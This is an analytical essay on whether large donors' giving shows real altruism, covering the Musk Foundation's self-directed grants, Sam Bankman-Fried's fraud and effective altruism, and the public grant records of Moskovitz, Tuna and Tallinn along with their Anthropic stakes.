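The Foundation counts as a school, and therefore as a public charity with no minimum payout. When the Musk Foundation sends it Tesla shares, the transfer counts towards the 5% rule even if The Foundation never spends anything. Its school has room for just under 50 children. According to Novaknown, a small news site that reviewed The Foundation's tax returns, The Foundation received $407 million of Tesla shares in the year to June 2025, sold none of them and spent $767,579. Its net assets grew from $270 million to $780 million.

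Of the $780 million, $733 million was in securities, which leaves at most about $47 million for everything else, including any land and buildings, which wouldn't appear among a year's expenses. Saving for something as expensive as a university would be a respectable reason to hold that much, and the school may simply be at an early stage, since spending rose ninefold in a year. But until it grows far larger, most of the money will have passed through two of Musk's nonprofits without paying for any teaching, and Birchall's organisation can keep voting the Tesla shares.

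Other grants have gone to donor-advised funds, including $20 million in 2025 to one that Musk advises. The Economist examined about $1 billion that the Musk Foundation paid out between 2020 and 2024. More than 58% went to The Foundation and almost 10% to donor-advised funds. All other recipients got roughly $320 million over those four and a half years, and about $70 million more in 2025.

Some of the remaining gifts also served Musk's interests. *Half of Elon Musk’s charitable spending appears to benefit tycoon’s empire* (Hetzner, 2024) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that about half of the foundation's donations in 2021 and 2022 benefited his businesses, partners or family in some way. One of its largest gifts was $55 million to a children's hospital, part of a fundraising campaign built around a SpaceX flight. The foundation also gave to local groups in south Texas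 after a SpaceX rocket exploded there and scattered debris. In 2025 it gave $9.4 million for patient care in Memphis, where xAI runs data centres that it wants to expand.

A hospital can treat just as many patients whatever the donor's reasons, but these gifts are weak evidence of altruism because a company that needed local goodwill might have made them anyway. By contrast, according to a column in the Daily Maverick (2026), the money of MacKenzie Scott and Melinda French Gates goes "to other people's institutions, for other people's priorities".

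### Is giving well too hard?

Musk says he wants to help people but that it is very difficult to do well. In a December 2025 podcast, he said it is easy to give for "the appearance of goodness" and very hard to give for "the reality of goodness", as Lake (2026) reported in *Elon Musk on MacKenzie Scott giving away $26 billion of her fortune*. In June 2026, when someone wrote online that MacKenzie Scott's donations were making the world worse, Musk replied, "Sadly, yes."

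He is right about the difficulty, as the argument over the OpenAI Foundation shows. But a donor who finds a task hard and cares about the result will usually spend time on it or hire people who can do it. Musk reports working one hour a week for his foundation, which has no employees. In 2024 Birchall also reported one hour, and the third director, Matilda Simon, reported six minutes. If those hours are accurate, the three directors gave away more than $4 million for every hour they worked. Staff in Musk's family office may do some unrecorded work, but foundations of this size normally employ specialists to choose grants and check the results.

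The grants show little sign of a search for the best opportunities. Excluding The Foundation and the donor-advised funds, 50 recipients received $69 million in 2024, an average of just under $1.4 million each. They included an institute for Roman culture, which received $1 million, and a sheriff's office near Austin, which received $15,000 for working dogs. GiveDirectly, whose cash transfers would have been an easy way to help very poor people on a large scale, received $1.4 million.

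The foundation's website lists AI safety among its causes. None of the purposes given for its 2024 grants mentions AI, although the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $1.5 million for unspecified research. The omission is striking because Musk has warned about AI for years and has $16 billion set aside for charity.

Some evidence favours Musk. In 2025 his foundation gave $5.9 million to Slingshot Memphis, a nonprofit that measures whether anti-poverty programmes work, which a donor concerned with effectiveness might support. Recipients also told The Economist that his relaxed way of giving resembled Scott's, and charities generally like donors who don't interfere. But this approach is odd for someone who thinks most giving goes wrong, because he has more reason than most donors to check on his grants.

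The difficulty of giving well is at best a reason to make grants slowly. It doesn't explain why most of the grants go to Musk's own school, unless he thinks the school is by far the best charity available. If he does, it is hard to see why the school has spent so little.

### Companies as a gift to humanity

Musk regards his companies as his main contribution to humanity. According to The Economist, he has in mind Tesla's electric cars, SpaceX's exploration of space and the political debate on X, his social network. He has called philanthropy "bullshit", and he led the dismantling of the US government's humanitarian aid agency.

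Even if electric cars have done more good than any donation Musk could have made, that would not show that he built Tesla out of altruism. Tesla has also made him one of the richest people in history, so a founder who cared only about money would have been just as eager to build it. Building a profitable company is evidence of altruism only when the founder gives up profit for the mission, and outsiders would have to look for those decisions one at a time.

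The argument that Musk's companies are his gift also doesn't explain why he keeps the money. He could give away $80 billion of shares, a tenth of his fortune, and Tesla and SpaceX would have the same cash as before. He might answer that he needs the votes to keep the companies on course, but that is a reason to keep control rights, not wealth. In late 2025 he also secured a Tesla pay package worth up to $1 trillion. A larger personal stake in Tesla might give him more control, but it wouldn't otherwise add to the gift.

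Musk's forecast makes waiting even harder to justify. He recently told The Economist that AI will create such abundance that money will be irrelevant in as little as ten years. If he believes this, he should give soon, because money that can buy food or medicine now will by then be worthless to him and to any charity. The exception is money he needs for the companies he thinks will bring about the abundance, but his foundation can't spend its $16 billion on those, and it is also giving that money away slowly.

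Musk can move money quickly when he wants to. He gave at least $275 million to the Republican Party in the months before the 2026 elections, according to La Nación's *La filantropía de Elon Musk, bajo la lupa* (2026). That is about four times what his foundation gave in all of 2025 to recipients other than his own nonprofit and donor-advised fund. He may sincerely think elections matter more than charities. But political gifts can also bring influence over the government that regulates his companies, so they don't help show which motive is stronger.

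### A share for every child

In October 2026, Musk said he would give one SpaceX share to every child in the United States, almost immediately after Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund (Pillai, 2026, *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*). His gift would cost around $10 billion, or 1.2% of his fortune. The country has more than 70 million children, so each would get less than $150.

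Pillai thinks companies make such gifts to manage their reputations, because they expect the public to turn against them over lost jobs and data centres. The timing and the choice of recipients support this. A share for every child would reach tens of millions of families who vote and give them a small stake in SpaceX's success. Millionaires' children would get as much as children in poverty. The same $10 billion would do much more good among the world's poorest people, so the plan fairly closely fits Musk's description of giving for the appearance of goodness.

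The promise is a public statement, and Musk could withdraw it as easily as the Giving Pledge. But if he carried it out, it would be better evidence of altruistic commitment than anything his foundation has done. The shares would belong to the children, and neither Musk nor his staff could decide how to use them. The gift would also be about 25 times what his foundation has passed to independent organisations since 2020.

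## Large donors close to effective altruism: Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn

Sam Bankman-Fried gave generously when he was young, appeared to live simply and promised to donate nearly everything. A jury later convicted him of defrauding his customers of billions of dollars, and his case shows why generosity shouldn't be treated as proof of honesty. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are better examples of commitment, as is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype. They have given away their own money for years and disclosed where much of it went. But all of these donors invested in Anthropic, which makes their gifts to AI safety harder to interpret.

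### Bankman-Fried's reputation

As a student, Bankman-Fried learned about earning to give from Will MacAskill. He took a job at the trading firm Jane Street in 2014 and gave away about half of his pay, much of it to animal charities and effective altruist groups. In 2017 he started the trading firm Alameda Research, and in 2019 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which grew into a $32 billion company.

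Bankman-Fried said he would keep only about 1% of his earnings, or $100,000 a year if that was more, and he signed the Giving Pledge in 2022. Reporters liked the contrast between his fortune and his habits. Bloomberg, as quoted by The Blaze, described a man who "drives a Corolla, sleeps on a beanbag, and has a Robin Hood-like philosophy".

Bankman-Fried's gifts were small compared with what he had promised. In October 2021 Forbes put them at about $25 million, or 0.1% of his $22.5 billion fortune. His giving increased the next year, when his foundation's Future Fund committed roughly $160 million. Even if the fund had paid out all of that from his own money, he would have given away less than 1% of that fortune.

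Much of the money Bankman-Fried gave away belonged to FTX's customers. FTX had been passing their deposits to Alameda, and a rush of withdrawals in November 2022 exposed an $8 billion hole in the accounts, according to Bitcoin Magazine. At the trial, an accountant traced deposits into investments, property, political donations and charity. Some charities had to give the money back, and the organisation that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to repay about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

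Some of Bankman-Fried's signals of altruism were stronger than others. Giving away half of his salary as a trader was a real sacrifice, made with his own money before he was famous. His frugality took little sacrifice and was partly staged. He shared a penthouse in the Bahamas that cost about $30 million, and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated him, testified that he swapped a luxury company car for a Corolla because it was better for his image. His promise to give away nearly everything also took little sacrifice, since he could withdraw it whenever he liked. The grants of 2022 were false signals because he made them with other people's money, at no cost to himself.

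### The warnings

Time magazine reported in 2023 that MacAskill and other leaders of effective altruism were warned in 2018 and 2019, years before FTX failed, that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy. The warnings came mostly from people who had worked at Alameda. About half of its staff had quit in 2018, complaining of dishonesty, poor record-keeping and reckless management.

The people who complained did not predict that FTX would collapse or that Bankman-Fried would take customers' money. Staff who leave a start-up after a quarrel often speak badly of its founder, and the leaders who heard the complaints may have discounted them for that reason. They also had a strong incentive to discount them, since he was becoming one of the movement's two largest sources of money.

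Still, former colleagues had seen how he kept accounts and whether he told the truth, and his donations were not evidence of either. People who set the complaints aside because he was so generous were treating evidence of altruism as evidence of honesty. His frugality didn't help either, since living modestly does little to predict a person's own honesty, according to the research on executives' private lives.

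### "Mostly a front"

Days after FTX went bankrupt, Bankman-Fried exchanged messages with Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. She asked whether the "ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". Futurism reports that he answered "Yeah", then added that this wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot". He described a "dumb game" in which Westerners say the right things so that everyone likes them.

Many readers took this as a confession that he had never cared about doing good. He later said he had meant the things companies do to look virtuous, not his giving. The forum post *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF* raised another difficulty. Bankman-Fried seemed to admit in the messages that he had lied in earlier interviews for publicity, and much of what he told Piper looked like more lying for the same purpose. This makes his apparent admission of insincerity hard to use as evidence about his motives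 for giving.

Other evidence suggests that Bankman-Fried was sincere, and that his sincerity was part of what made him dangerous. Ellison testified that he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his utilitarian ethics, because only the consequences mattered. She also said he would accept a coin flip that might destroy the world, as long as a win made the world more than twice as good.

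An altruist can have more reason than a selfish person to take such bets. A second billion dollars does little for a billionaire who wants to spend it on themselves, so they should protect the first. A donor who thinks charities could use the second billion just as well may value the two equally, and will then accept any bet that pays off on average. Suppose this donor repeatedly stakes everything on a 51% chance of doubling it. Each bet raises the expected fortune by 2%, so ten in a row raise it by 22%. But the chance that any money is left after ten bets is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840.

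The Vox essay *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) blamed the collapse on "profound philosophical errors", and his taste for risk looks like one of them. But a taste for risk doesn't by itself lead to fraud. Even someone who cared only about the expected result should have counted customers' losses and the damage a scandal would do to the causes he supported.

Bankman-Fried's conviction establishes that he deceived people, but the courts did not need to settle which account of his motives is right, and they haven't. He argued on appeal that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would have got their money back in time. One of those investments was a stake in Anthropic, bought for about $500 million in 2022. It did very well, and Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, notes that it substantially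 helped to repay FTX's customers. The judges replied that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

The jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts in November 2023. The following March, the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. He lost his appeal in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, as ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports. A judge has also refused him a new trial. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and what he calls a "crushing fine", according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

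It seems most likely that Bankman-Fried had mixed motives. Giving away half his pay as a young trader suggests that he cared about charity at some point, and the penthouse suggests that he also cared about other things.

A stricter test of Bankman-Fried's character could have helped only if he was insincere. In that case, outsiders should have given him less credit for the car and the promises, and waited for large transfers of money that was clearly his. If he was sincere, he would have passed the test and taken the deposits anyway. An independent board, proper audits and separation of customers' money from his trading firm would have protected customers in either case, so these safeguards are a better response to the scandal than a stricter test.

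Bankman-Fried's early giving is also a reason to be cautious about other founders. The best evidence of Dario Amodei's sincerity is the donations he made as a student, which much resemble Bankman-Fried's. Such giving is good evidence that a person cared about strangers at the time, but it can't show how they will behave once they control billions of dollars and believe that the future depends on them.

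### Moskovitz and Tuna's record of grants

Moskovitz and Tuna signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, when both were in their mid-twenties, and soon began giving on a large scale. Tuna left her job as a reporter to run their foundation, Good Ventures. By 2025 they had given more than $3.9 billion, by Forbes's count. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-written reference page, puts their fortune at about $17 billion that year, which would make the share of it given away about 19%. Forbes gave Moskovitz its top score, which implies at least 20%, so it must have used a slightly different fortune or date. The true share is probably close to a fifth.

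That is slightly above the average for the 2010 signers who are still billionaires, and well above the figure of about 12% for that group when the pledge's founders are excluded. It is still far short of half, and on these figures the couple would need to give another $6.5 billion to pass the Institute for Policy Studies' test.

They may struggle to reach half at their present pace. According to Longterm Wiki, they donated over $600 million in 2025, though this may include shares moved into a nonprofit. If they gave $600 million every year and the rest of their fortune earned 5%, their giving share would climb for almost three decades, peak just below 40%, and then fall. But the couple could reach half by giving faster, and they have decades left to do so.

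Bella DeVaan, who co-wrote the institute's report, complained in eJewishPhilanthropy's *‘Old enough for a driver’s permit’* that signers prefer to give through intermediaries they control. Moskovitz and Tuna also use an intermediary, but it is more independent than most. They built Open Philanthropy with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and its professional staff research causes and recommend grants to Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and now runs funds that pool money from several donors, including a $125 million fund to reduce lead poisoning.

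Moskovitz and Tuna have kept some control over their giving. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding some kinds of work that the staff had supported, including research on the welfare of invertebrates and on whether digital minds could suffer. Even so, a donor who pays experts to find the best grants, and usually accepts their advice, is acting as someone who cares about the results would. The Musk Foundation, by contrast, has no employees.

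Longterm Wiki estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014. Outsiders can learn more from this record than from a promise. Moskovitz and Tuna could have stopped in any year but kept giving, even after Facebook's share price fell sharply in 2022, and the money left their control. They have also approved thousands of grants that hardly anyone noticed, whereas signing a pledge is a single decision, often made at a moment of good publicity.

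Open Philanthropy lists the recipient, amount and purpose of each grant it publishes. These grants include $500,000 for research into drugs that could be added to bed nets to kill malaria parasites inside mosquitoes, and $30,000 for a film about the abuse of farm animals in Europe. Sinergia Animal, which campaigns for farm animals in Southeast Asia and Latin America, received $3.3 million. It is hard to think of a selfish reason for a software billionaire to fund such grants, since they win little admiration from most of the public and do nothing for his companies.

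These choices are public, so someone who thinks that animals matter less than people, or that bed nets are a better use of money than research, can object to a particular grant. Under the Giving Pledge, critics have nothing that specific to dispute until the signer dies.

### Tallinn's yearly accounts

Tallinn made a much smaller promise, but anybody could check it. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020), he committed to giving at least a set amount each year from 2020 to 2024, and he reported the results every spring. From 2021 the minimum was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. He counted only "endpoint grants", meaning money that reached its final recipients, so he couldn't meet the target by moving money into a fund of his own.

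| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum he had promised | Endpoint grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million |

The 2021 figures come from *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) and the 2024 figures from *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025). Tallinn's 2024 total excludes $2 million of administration and software costs.

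The formula was tied to the price of ether, so the pledge grew with crypto fortunes, unlike a pledge fixed in dollars. But using the lowest price of the year favoured Tallinn. By the end of 2021, 20,000 ether was worth more than $70 million, about five times what he had to give that year. He exceeded his target by half, but that is less impressive than it sounds because he set the target himself and it was modest.

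The pledge had no more legal force than the Giving Pledge, but it was stronger because it came due every year and anyone with a price chart could have calculated a shortfall. If he had fallen short, he would have had to explain himself within months. A founder who cared mainly about reputation would therefore have had more reason to avoid this kind of promise than one that falls due at death.

Readers still have to trust Tallinn's totals, though they can check many of the grants behind them. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A panel of recommenders estimates how much good extra money would do at each applicant, and an algorithm combines those estimates with Tallinn's own to propose grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists most of the recipients in a round worth $34.3 million and notes that a few recommendations might never become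 grants.

Tallinn's five-year pledge had ended by the 2025 round. He had promised only to put in at least $10 million, and the final recommendations came to more than three times that. Someone giving only to keep a public promise would probably have cut back once it expired.

Tallinn's accounts of his giving leave out his wealth, so they don't show how large a sacrifice he makes. Longterm Wiki estimates that he has given more than $150 million and has a fortune of about $900 million, which means he has given away around 14% of the combined total. On that estimate, he gave away nearly 6% of his wealth in 2024, about ten times the rate of the richest American households. But the estimate may badly understate his wealth if he has kept his shares in Anthropic. If he is now worth $3 billion, the share he has given away is only about 5%.

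### Donors who own part of an AI company

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz was another early investor. Tallinn has said, roughly, that his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that he is open to improving it. The argument for the policy is that if careful investors stay out, others will buy the same shares and spend the profits on something else.

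One critic told Tallinn that investing in a company can look like endorsing it and may make it socially harder to criticise the company later. The critic also thought that ordinary venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic anyway. That weakens both the charge that Tallinn's money sped up AI and the claim that Anthropic needed investors who cared about safety.

Moskovitz, who held a non-voting seat on Anthropic's board for a time, now sounds uneasy about his investment in the company. On the day of the listing, he told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down (reproduced in Jacobine 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). In early 2025, the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally from selling it. The stake was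 worth about $500 million at the time, according to Longterm Wiki, and would now be worth billions.

Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of Anthropic shares to a nonprofit is better evidence of altruistic commitment than a pledge to donate future gains, because they gave up the gains before they knew how large they would be. The transfer removes their personal profit but only part of their conflict of interest. If the nonprofit makes grants, it can make more of them when Anthropic's share price rises, so if the couple care about those grants, they still have a reason to want the company to do well. Their spokesman wouldn't name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell who controls the shares or what they will pay for.

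Financial self-interest poorly explains the size of these donors' gifts to AI safety. Someone with $2 billion of Anthropic shares who gave $50 million to safety research would break even only if the gift raised the share price by 2.5%, and few research grants could do that. Self-interest might still affect which groups get the money. Choosing a group that criticises OpenAI over one that criticises Anthropic costs the donor nothing, and the donor may not notice the bias.

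The problem is greater for Tallinn than for Moskovitz and Tuna. By Longterm Wiki's figures, about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round went to AI safety, compared with roughly 8% of all the money Coefficient Giving has directed. Most of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving goes to causes unrelated to the value of an AI company, such as malaria and farm animals, so it is easier to read as evidence of altruism. But the 8% amounts to $336 million, which Longterm Wiki estimates is around 60% of outside funding for the field, so any bias in it could affect a large share of the people who study AI risk.

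Gifts and jobs, as well as shares, connect these donors to the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was still purely a nonprofit, and Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021 (Fortune, 2025). Another senior employee of Open Philanthropy followed him to Anthropic, and the announcement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, prompted an argument about equity. One commenter thought that people who judge whether a model is safe should make sure they won't lose huge sums if they decide it isn't. An Anthropic employee who owns shares replied that owning them didn't affect their decisions much, and that the good they could do with the money was worth it. The employee may be right, but people are poor judges of their own bias, and outsiders can't check.

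In ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat at the AI table*, other philanthropic investors each said they were prepared to sell their shares if Anthropic abandoned its values. They also acknowledged that their presence might make the company look better than it deserves. Now that the shares trade publicly, selling them would take no money from Anthropic and would pass them to someone who probably cares less about safety, so the threat would work mainly by embarrassing the company.

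Public positions that could hurt the investment are more informative. In 2023 Tallinn signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which would have applied to Anthropic too. But a pause might also have helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI, which was then well ahead. That motive cannot explain Moskovitz's statement. He made it on the day Anthropic went public as one of the leaders in the field, and he named the company he wanted to slow down.
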